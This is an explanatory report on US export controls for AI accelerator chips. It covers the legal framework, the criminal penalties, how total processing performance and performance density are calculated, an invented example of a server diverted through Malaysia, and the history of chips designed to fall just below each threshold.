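# Compute thresholds in law for AI chips, and criminal penalties for trading them without a licence

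## How selling an AI chip can become a crime

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. Countries have long applied such controls to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that also have a military use. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, and a person who wilfully ships one to China without a licence can go to prison. A company in Ohio can buy a thousand of the same chips without a licence. Whether a sale is a crime depends on how fast the chip is, where it goes, who controls the buyer and how much the seller knew.

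### The goods, and why governments control them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the many multiplications needed to train and run AI models. It does thousands of similar small calculations at the same time, whereas a laptop's main processor handles a few varied tasks quickly. Accelerators developed from graphics chips, so people in the trade still call them GPUs (graphics processing units). Nvidia is the leading maker, and its H200 is a useful example because US rules name it, along with AMD's rival MI325X.

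Few customers buy a bare chip. The manufacturer packages the processor with fast memory and mounts the package on a board. A server company then fits several boards, very often eight, into a metal case with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. Data centres stack servers in racks, and some makers now sell a whole rack, with dozens of accelerators wired together, as one product. A law that named only chips would therefore miss most of the trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the export rules, lists the chips under one entry of its control list and computers that contain them under another. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) added paragraphs marked ".z" for goods that fall under other entries but meet the same chip limits. These paragraphs matter because many servers also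 count as encryption equipment, which has its own entries.

The official reason for these controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the October 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for leading AI models, including civilian ones.

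Chips are also easier to police than trained models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, can copy them for free, while chips come from very few factories and have to be physically shipped. The US also tried to control weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave them their own export control number and set up a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of it, including the entry for weights.

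### From Congress to a control number

Congress supplied the authority for chip export controls in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on 13 August 2018 and sets no chip speeds itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), ECRA authorises the government to keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unauthorised shipments. It also exempts the resulting rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and wait for comments, so BIS can issue them quickly. BIS released its latest chip rule on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way.

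The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this authority to write the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A person may trade without a licence, BIS says, "unless the regulations affirmatively state such a requirement." A shipment needs a licence only if two conditions hold. The item must be "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it, and a provision must require a licence for that item to that destination, user or use. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns readers not to confuse the two conditions. For example, a small graphics card and a rack of H200s may both be subject to the EAR while only the rack needs a licence for Malaysia.

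The control number (ECCN) is the code for an entry on the US list of controlled goods, and it links the goods to the licence requirement. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. Machines that contain such chips fall under 4A090, in the computer category. Entry 3A090 describes chips mostly by numerical measures, chiefly total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Other parts of the EAR impose the licence requirement. Section 742.6 bases it on the destination, section 744.23 on who the buyer is, and section 744.24, new in November 2026, on what a data centre does with the machines.

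A chip that requires a licence can still be exported legally if BIS approves the sale. Under its rule of January 2026, BIS decides case by case on direct exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include the H200. The seller must meet conditions such as independent testing in the US. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Exporting an H200 to China can therefore be legal with a licence and a crime without one.

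The section of the U.S. Code headed *Penalties* makes it unlawful to violate ECRA or "any regulation, order, license, or other authorization" under it. A wilful violation, meaning one where the person knew the conduct was unlawful, is a crime that carries up to twenty years in prison for an individual. The statute does not specify which chips are covered. BIS can also impose administrative penalties, usually without proving any knowledge.

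### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export, but this has little bearing on servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a reexport as a shipment of an item subject to the EAR "from one foreign country to another foreign country". An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or for what, within a single foreign country, even if the item does not move.

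The Code of Federal Regulations treats a shipment that merely passes through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination, so sellers cannot make it lawful by splitting the journey into two legs.

### One server, from Texas to Shenzhen

In this invented example, a reseller in Texas gets an order in December 2026 from a small cloud-computing company in Malaysia for one server with eight H200s. The server goes to Malaysia and, some weeks later, on to a laboratory in Shenzhen.

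The first consideration is performance, the only fact in this example that will not change. The H200 exceeds the limit in 3A090, so the server containing it falls under 4A090. If the server held eight modest graphics chips instead, most of the steps described below would need no licence.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship such a server to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, all of which BIS considers likely staging posts for diversion (the movement of goods to a user or country other than the authorised one). According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will consider how well each country runs its own export controls when deciding on applications. No licence is needed if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US and the exporter files monthly reports. Our Malaysian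 buyer has no such parent, so the reseller needs a licence. If the reseller ships without one, the violation is complete when the server leaves the United States, even if the server then stays in Malaysia permanently.

If the same server had left in September 2026, it would have been much less clear whether the reseller needed a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had promised not to enforce it. But BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, told exporters that they still needed a licence, wherever the buyer was located, if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That requirement dates from November 2023. If the Malaysian company belongs to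 a group in Shenzhen, the reseller needed a licence in September just as it does in December. To check this, the reseller may have to trace several levels of ownership in company registers.

BIS has since read the requirement more broadly. The older rule covers shipments "for an entity" headquartered in one of those places. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble to the November rule, in which BIS maintains that these words always covered a Chinese company that buys indirectly, or that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that took a narrower view to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals contestable. That objection seems strong in criminal cases, because a preamble from 2026 is poor evidence of what a seller in 2024 knew to be unlawful.

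Knowledge can also change a shipment's legal destination. Suppose the reseller has an email in which the buyer mentions the laboratory in Shenzhen. Malaysia is then only a stop on the way, so the reseller is exporting to China from the start, and a licence for Malaysia would not cover the sale. If the reseller names the Malaysian company as the end user in its export papers, that false statement is a separate unlawful act. Without the email, a reseller with a valid licence and a plausible customer has probably committed no crime, whatever the customer does later.

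If the cloud company sells the server to a firm across town after it arrives, the sale is an in-country transfer, and the November rule requires a licence for transfers within Malaysia as well as shipments to it. If the company instead keeps the server and rents it over the internet to the laboratory, the new data-centre control applies only above 12 million TPP of computing power provided to companies from China or the other listed places. The server's eight chips, at under 21,000 TPP each, total less than 168,000 TPP, and the company would need more than 570 such chips to cross the threshold. A small operator may still be at legal risk, because BIS's reading of "for an entity" depends on the Chinese customer's share of the data centre, and the laboratory's share of a one-server data centre could easily be all of it.

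The Malaysian company then ships the server to Shenzhen, which is a reexport. The EAR can apply even if the company has never operated in the US, because coverage depends on the goods. Items of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Chips made abroad, as most of Nvidia's are, can also be subject to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods made with American technology or software. Such a chip stays covered inside a foreign-made server. The reexport needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS would have reviewed a direct sale of the same H200s from Texas to Shenzhen case by case, so routing them through Malaysia makes a licence harder to get.

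People other than the seller can also be liable. It is unlawful to buy, store, finance, transport or service an item knowing that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. This covers the freight forwarder and the lender, and on its face also a technician who, a year later, repairs a server exported illegally to Shenzhen, knowing how it got there. In each case, the dispute will usually be over what the person knew.

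Applied Materials, a California maker of chip-making equipment, made roughly this kind of sale in 2021 and 2022, when it sent machines to its Korean affiliate for assembly and then on to China without a licence. It needed one because the customer was on the Entity List, the US register of companies that need special permission to receive American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security settled the case with an administrative penalty, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). The sums are larger with AI servers. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports allegations that $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered machines reached China through intermediaries, a controversy that surrounds the server maker Super Micro Computer. The Entity List also includes buyers of AI chips. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, along with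 six other Southeast Asian firms.

### What a drafter has to decide

The Texas server was a controlled item only because of the measure the rules used. A customs officer cannot apply a term like "advanced chip" without a definition, and the possible measures (speed, speed per square millimetre, memory bandwidth, and the links between chips) do not all cover the same products. The drafter must then set a threshold and decide how to handle manufacturers that design chips to fall just below it. The drafter must also decide whether to put the threshold in regulations, which BIS can change within days, or in the statute, which only Congress can change. The Standard reports that one pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing such changes.

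The drafter must also decide how the law treats quantity and products that closely resemble the listed ones, two questions that drug, gun and cigarette laws have dealt with for decades. For the shipment to Malaysia, it made no difference whether the reseller sold one server or a thousand, but for remote access the total was decisive. The drafter must then settle how far the law follows a machine after its first lawful sale, who has to monitor it, and whether a violation leads to an administrative penalty or a prosecution. A prosecution needs evidence that these were the listed chips and that this seller knew the law forbade the sale. In the invented case, much of that evidence is in Malaysia, along with the person who sent the server to China, so a good deal depends on whether Malaysian law also treats the sale as an offence.

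## Choosing what to measure, and calculating it

The H200s in the Texas server fall under 3A090 because of a figure anyone can calculate from the manufacturer's datasheet. BIS uses four such measures. TPP and performance density determine whether a chip is on the control list. TPP and DRAM bandwidth, the speed of data transfer between a chip and its memory, determine whether BIS will review a direct sale to China case by case. The January 2026 rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, the speed of a chip's links to other devices, but requires an applicant to report it and a laboratory to check it. Some bills in Congress would write memory and interconnect limits into the statute.

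### Total processing performance

Most of the work in training or running an AI model is one small calculation done over and over: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate. The formula for TPP appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and the January 2026 rule refers back to it:

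TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, most often 8 or 16 bits. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. In practice, a reader can therefore multiply the speed on the datasheet (in TOPS for whole numbers, TFLOPS for numbers with a fractional part) by the bit length. BIS gives the example of 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Both give a TPP of 4,800, the threshold at which a chip falls under the top tier of 3A090 whatever its size.

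The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones in the same time. A rule that counted only operations would give the same chip two different speeds, depending on the bit length.

An earlier version, in force from October 2022, multiplied "bits" by "TOPS" without defining an operation. Commenters pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two would have halved the result.

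TPP is a fair guide to training speed because training a large model mostly consists of doing a fixed amount of arithmetic. A run of 10^25 operations would take 10,000 H200s about 12 days at their peak 16-bit speed. It would take the same number of H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, about 78 days. No real cluster runs at its peak, so both runs would take longer, but the ratio roughly shows how much slower the H20s would be.

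### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area". A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all the logic dies (those that calculate rather than store data) made with "non-planar" transistors, the upright kind that replaced flat ones in advanced chips.

BIS added performance density in October 2023 to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit with a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer cut an H200 into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 19.4 because it would also have an eighth of the silicon. The top tier of 3A090 also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would cover all eight pieces. If the designer cut the chip into ten, each piece would have a TPP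 of 1,583 and fall outside that tier.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to this in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024). It saw no security reason why high density should disqualify a chip under 4,800 TPP from a licence exception that BIS offered for less powerful ones. Eight small chips can replace one large chip only if they exchange data fast enough to work on the same problem, and 3A090 contains no test of that. The objection is therefore strong for small chips with slow links, but much weaker for chips built to work in groups.

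### Memory and interconnect bandwidth

The January 2026 rule defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, at which data moves between a chip and its memory chips, whether the memory sits inside the same package, as on the H200, or separately on the board, as on a graphics card. Bandwidth matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read practically the whole model from memory to produce each word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. At 3,350 gigabytes a second, an H100 can read the whole model about 48 times a second, and an H200 can read it about 69 times. A chip serving many users at once can produce more words in total, because it can answer several of them on each pass.

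Interconnect bandwidth is the combined transfer rate, in both directions, over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. It includes the slot connection to the host computer but not traffic to other chips in the same package. The H200 has 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's own link between its chips, and 128 over the slot connection, for a total of 1,028. Large training runs spread one model over thousands of chips that must continually exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle.

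BIS also wrote notes to keep designers from leaving bandwidth out of both definitions. If a chip reaches distant memory over an interconnect, and that traffic already counts as interconnect bandwidth, the DRAM total excludes it. Bandwidth on any route to memory that the interconnect total omits must be counted as DRAM bandwidth.

The 2022 version of 3A090 included a transfer-rate test. When a commenter asked how to calculate it, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in October 2023 that it was keeping the parameter, but the revised entry in the same document uses only total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

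### Seven products worked out

Nvidia (2026) lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with the footnote "With sparsity." Many of the numbers in a trained model are zero, or close enough that engineers can set them to zero, and sparsity lets the chip skip the multiplications that involve them. According to Nvidia, this doubles the speed of the standard operations. BIS requires the figure without sparsity, so 1,979 becomes 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. Halving the 8-bit figure of 3,958 and multiplying by 8 gives the same TPP.

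The H100 rows below apply the same method to Nvidia's datasheet. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA H100* and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* both give the die area as 814 square millimetres, and the H200 uses the same die. The inputs for the MI325X, H20 and RTX 4090 are commonly cited rounded figures, not taken from a current datasheet. Anyone who needs one of those three rows for a filing should get the maker's own number.

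| Chip | 16-bit speed without sparsity (TFLOPS) | TPP | Performance density | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, SXM version | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 1,028 |
| Nvidia H100, PCIe version | 756.5 | 12,104 | 14.9 | 2,000 | 728 |
| Nvidia H200, SXM version | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 1,028 |
| Nvidia H200, NVL version | 835.5 | 13,368 | 16.4 | 4,800 | 1,028 |
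| AMD MI325X | about 1,307 | about 20,900 | about 9 or 23, depending on the area counted | about 6,000 | about 1,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | about 148 | about 2,370 | about 2.9 | about 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | about 330 | about 5,300 | about 8.7 | about 1,000 | about 64 |

(SXM modules plug into a special server board, while the PCIe and NVL versions are cards for an ordinary slot.)

The H100 and H200 have identical TPP and density, although the H200's memory is over 40 per cent faster. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, so it could make about 57 passes a second on the 70-gigabyte model, compared with 48 for the H100. A regulator looking only at TPP would badly underrate the H20 for running large models.

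The RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeds 4,800 TPP, but its links have about a sixteenth of the H200's bandwidth, which makes it poorly suited to large clusters. The MI325X's TPP is less than half a per cent below 21,000, where case-by-case review for China ends, so a small difference in the method of calculation could put it over that limit.

### Where two honest calculators disagree

BIS defines a chip's TPP as the highest value that any number format gives. This matters for chips such as Nvidia's H200, whose speed Nvidia lists in eight ways. The most precise format, at 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, would give a TPP of 4,288, which is below 4,800 and would put the H200 in the lower tier of 3A090. For operations that multiply numbers of unequal length, the calculation uses the longer length.

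Sparsity causes larger errors, because people tend to leave out the footnote when they copy the figures. AI-HPC's *H200 Hardware Architecture*, a guide for engineers, wrongly labels the 3,958 figure "dense", meaning without sparsity. A compliance officer who trusted that label would calculate a TPP of 31,664 and conclude that an application to sell H200s to China faces a presumption of denial, when the chip in fact qualifies for case-by-case review.

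Datasheets also change. An H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024) gives the 16-bit speed as 2,000 rather than 1,979, which raises the TPP from 15,832 to 16,000. An increase of the same size, one per cent, would put the MI325X over 21,000. For the slot version of the H200, OpenZeka's *NVIDIA H200 Tensor Core GPU*, a reseller's page, lists 1,979 where Nvidia now lists 1,671, so the TPP is either 15,832 or 13,368 depending on the page used. BIS says to assume the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", where "annual" is evidently a slip for "a manual". Read literally, this means that an old brochure with optimistic figures would permanently set the chip's TPP.

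It is harder to decide which clock speed to use. HMC Tech lists three for the slot version of the H100: a base of 1.06 gigahertz, a boost of 1.75, and 1.62 for the units that do the AI arithmetic. Nvidia's published speed corresponds to 1.62. At the boost clock the TPP would be about 13,100 instead of 12,104, and at the base clock about 7,900. BIS asks for the "maximum value theoretically possible", which suggests the boost clock, but it also assumes that this equals the maker's highest claim, which suggests the datasheet figure. The choice doesn't matter for a chip well over the threshold, but for one just under it, an expert could defend either reading.

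BIS adds up TPP over all the processing units "on the integrated circuit", but many products now hold several dies in one package, and BIS uses the term for both the package and the die. The manufacturing notes to 3A090 refer to the "final packaged IC", while the January 2026 rule refers to traffic between a chip and "other ICs on the same package". Counting each die separately would halve the TPP of a package with two equal dies. The better view is that the package counts, since BIS tells exporters to add up the area of every qualifying logic chiplet (a small die that designers combine with others) within it. It would still be safer to define the term in the entry.

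That advice about area comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). Exporters must include memory cells on a logic die and every layer of stacked logic. They leave out high-bandwidth memory and any chiplet with flat transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older factory. In AMD's MI325X, eight compute dies sit on four larger base dies that carry cache and connections. The chip's density is about 23 if only the compute dies are counted, and about 9 if the base dies, which AMD also has made on a non-planar process, are included. Both are above 5.92, and the chip's TPP puts it under 3A090 anyway, but a smaller chip of the same construction could fall above or below the density threshold depending on whether its base dies are counted.

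### Who does the measuring

For most sales, the exporter does the calculation. Under *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, as published by CustomsMobile, a licence applicant must add up the TPP of every chip in each item and enter the total on the form. BIS encourages applicants to show their calculations. No outside body checks them before the applicant submits the form.

Manufacturers can calculate these figures easily, but resellers often cannot. AMD (2026) publishes export-control values for its server processors, but they use an older measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, and AMD warns that they may change without notice. When a user called Ioan1 asked on Intel's community forum for the two figures needed to classify an ordinary processor under 3A090, and where to find them, an Intel representative replied that the company had a different forum for such questions. Density is the hardest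 figure for outsiders to calculate because they need to know the area of each die. At least for the licence exception for less powerful chips, BIS advises sellers who lack this figure to authorise BIS to ask the designer, and adds that BIS will probably have it already.

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that reasonable parties could read the rules differently, so that companies with similar products ended up with different compliance practices. This ambiguity is an inconvenience in a licensing system, but it is more serious where a prosecutor has to prove that the seller knew a licence was necessary.

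For direct sales to China under the January 2026 policy, BIS requires a qualified third-party laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States, rather than relying on the exporter's calculations. The laboratory must be headquartered in the US, must not be controlled by a company from China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and must do its testing on US customs territory. It may not hold a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export beyond its fee. BIS can revoke a laboratory's status at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another qualified laboratory.

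Factories outside the US make most of these chips, so the testing requirement brings them into the country first. According to the legal commentary *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff on arrival.

The laboratory has to confirm that the product's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and amount of memory inside the package are at or below the figures in the licence application. It does not have to confirm performance density, or peak power consumption, which the applicant must also report. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the testing in its press release as verifying the product's "performance and security", but the rule gives the laboratory no security standard to apply. The certification's only security section is the applicant's own description of the buyer's premises.

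A laboratory cannot measure a chip's theoretical peak performance directly. On the standard supercomputer benchmark, H100 machines achieve between 55 and 59 trillion 64-bit operations a second per chip, against a peak of 67 trillion on the datasheet. To establish the peak, a technician has to find out how many arithmetic units are active and at what clock speed, then do the same calculation as everyone else. A test result well below the stated peak is weak evidence that the peak is right, though a result above it would prove the application wrong.

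BIS also lets the laboratory test a representative sample of a batch and sets no minimum sample size. If half the chips in a shipment of 1,000 were a faster model, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include one. If only ten were, the sample would miss all of them about 82 per cent of the time, and the laboratory would have to test roughly 260 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The chips could also become faster after the test, because some makers limit a product's speed through settings in its built-in software, which a later update might remove. Elsewhere in the same supplement, BIS asks exporters of machine-tool controllers whether the device "has been downgraded, and if so can it be upgraded in future". For AI chips it asks only for an explanation of any changes to the specifications since launch. BIS does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers or seal the crates,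 so a certificate does not by itself show that the chips in a Chinese data centre are the ones the laboratory passed.

There is little experience with the system so far. On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Limited deliveries had arrived by late August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

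### Other ways to define the goods

A theoretical peak is a cruder basis for a legal threshold than measured speed, since buyers care about what a chip does with a real model, but it doesn't change after the chip goes on sale, and a prosecutor can prove it with a brochure. Courts would struggle with measured speeds because they depend on the test conditions. Nvidia advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 at running Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and 1.6 times as fast on the larger GPT-3, though the two chips have the same TPP. In the Llama comparison, Nvidia ran the H100 on 8 requests at a time and the H200 on 32. Another choice of model, batch size or software would have produced another ratio. Software also improves after a chip goes on sale, so a chip could cross a threshold based on measured speed with no change to its hardware. A maker who wanted to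 stay under the threshold could release slow software until the sale went through.

It is easier still to prove that a chip is on a list of named products, since the name is on the invoice and usually on the chip. But such a list also goes out of date fastest, because a maker can give a near-identical chip a new name, which the list won't cover until the government updates it. One name can also cover chips with different performance. "H100", for example, covers one version with a TPP of 15,832 and another with 12,104. When exporters asked BIS for a list of chips eligible for the licence exception, it declined, saying its decisions also depended on the buyer, the use and the volume. That is a reason not to publish a list of approved sales, but a weaker reason not to publish a list of chips with their TPP and density, which would settle most of the disputes described above. BIS does name the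 H200 and MI325X in the January 2026 rule, but only as examples of chips that meet the numerical criteria.

The third possibility is to look at how the chip was made. BIS already does this for chip factories and packaging companies, which know the manufacturing process and the size of the die but may not know how fast a customer's design will run, and have reason to doubt what the customer tells them. Under the 2025 text, they must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the top tier of 3A090. They can rebut this with figures from a designer that BIS trusts, or by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory. A factory may estimate the count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process can fit on a square millimetre, although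 BIS concedes that the result may be much too high.

The H100, with 80 billion transistors, is far over the limit. Evasion is difficult because a designer cannot hide the area of a die from the factory that makes it. Transistor count would be too broad as a general definition, since some laptop processors have more than 30 billion transistors and are unsuited to AI data centres, but it works as a presumption because the factory can rebut it.

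These rules are also hard to draft correctly. In one paragraph of the 2025 note, BIS requires factories to presume that a chip is under control if its package is "below 30 billion transistors", which is the reverse of what the preceding paragraphs provide. A licensing officer would apply the intended rule despite the mistake, but a defendant in a criminal case could fairly argue that the text should be read literally.

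## Drawing the line, and the chips built just below it

TPP and performance density have no legal effect until BIS sets numerical limits on them, which it did in October 2022 and again in October 2023. Each time, Nvidia was soon selling Chinese customers chips just under the new limits. In 2025 the government dealt with one of those chips by letter. In January 2026 BIS added a second kind of limit, set just above chips already on sale.

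### October 2022: a limit modelled on the A100

The first limit came in a letter of 26 August 2022, in which the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, then its main data-centre chip, or the forthcoming H100. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Six weeks later BIS wrote a similar general rule, which created entry 3A090. The entry covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure later called TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with chips other than memory. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, and its NVLink connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

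The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. Supercomputers depend on fast links between chips, which is presumably why the drafters set limits on link speed as well as computing speed. The bureau also created a much lower tier, 3A991.p, which starts at 8 trillion operations a second according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Sellers of those chips needed a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

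A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by slowing the links between chips. The A800, announced in November 2022, was an A100 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which followed in 2023, was an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400. Including the slot connection, the totals were 464 and 528, both under the threshold of 600. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic speed. The H800 kept the H100's speed on the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers that matter for AI, but lost nearly all its speed on 64-bit numbers, which engineers use for physical simulations such as weapons modelling.

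The loss was modest for AI training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in roughly eight weeks, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15 per cent, to manage communication between chips, though H100s would also have needed some of that work.

### October 2023: density replaces the links

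BIS dropped the link test a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security had received 43 responsive comments on the first rule and had worked with its industry advisory committees on the parameters of 3A090. It replaced the four performance paragraphs with two simpler ones, which still apply:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
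| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The A800 and H800 now needed a licence no matter how slow their links were. Paragraph .b covered weaker chips, which a seller could send to China under a new licence exception after notifying BIS. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this the "grey zone" of chips that fell below the main limit but might still defeat the rule's purpose, so the government wanted to see them before they were shipped.

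BIS published the rule on 17 October, with most provisions due to take effect 30 days later. Some companies had asked for longer delays to study such rules. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Nvidia disclosed that the government had put the company's licence requirement into effect early, on 23 October.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also avoided the grey zone. Its TPP is about 2,368, which is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 at which the first line of paragraph .b begins, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 in the second line. Nvidia built it on the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but made most of the arithmetic capacity unavailable, so each H20 used as much advanced factory output as an H100 and did about 15 per cent of the arithmetic. BIS no longer limited link speed and had never limited memory speed, so Nvidia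 restored NVLink to the full 900 gigabytes a second and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

Gaming cards have a different limit, because a note to 3A090 exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090, at about 5,300, exceeded that limit. At the end of December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, a version with about a tenth of the processing cores switched off and a TPP of about 4,700. Its density of about 7.7 would put a data-centre chip in the top tier, so the card's legal status depends on how Nvidia markets it as well as on its speed.

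In early December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20 went on sale anyway, and the government did not control it until 16 months after her warning.

### April 2025: a letter about one chip

The government did this without changing 3A090. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China or to companies headquartered there. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a particular company by giving it what lawyers call an "is informed" notice. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. The notice also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the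 two. BIS had left both features out of 3A090 in 2023.

A notice of this kind works quickly and lets the government restrict one product without rewriting the rule for everyone. It binds the company that receives it, so a reseller with H20s in stock but no letter had to go by the published entry, under which the H20 was not a 3A090 chip.

The H20 also exposed an inconsistency in the rules on memory. In December 2024 BIS had added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to the entry as 3A090.c (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, 2024). 3A090.c does not apply to memory packaged with a processor. For four months a Chinese company therefore needed a licensed supplier to get the stacks but could freely buy an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of such memory.

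Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in H20 stock and purchase commitments. In July 2025 it announced that the government had promised to grant licences after all, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200.

### January 2026: limits set above existing chips

The rule that followed did not change the 3A090 thresholds, so exporting an H200 to China still requires a licence. The rule's two limits, 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, determine only which applications qualify for case-by-case review.

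The table shows how close each chip came to the relevant limit. The A800, H800, H20 and 4090 D figures are commonly cited values, rounded where the sources differ.

| Chip | Limit | Chip's value | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s interconnect (2022) | 464 | 23% |
| H800 | 600 GB/s interconnect (2022) | 528 | 12% |
| H20 | 2,400 TPP (2023) | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,800 TPP (2023) | about 4,700 | about 2% |
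| H200 | 21,000 TPP (2026) | 15,832 | 25% |
| H200 | 6,500 GB/s memory (2026) | 4,800 | 26% |
| MI325X | 21,000 TPP (2026) | about 20,900 | under 0.5% |
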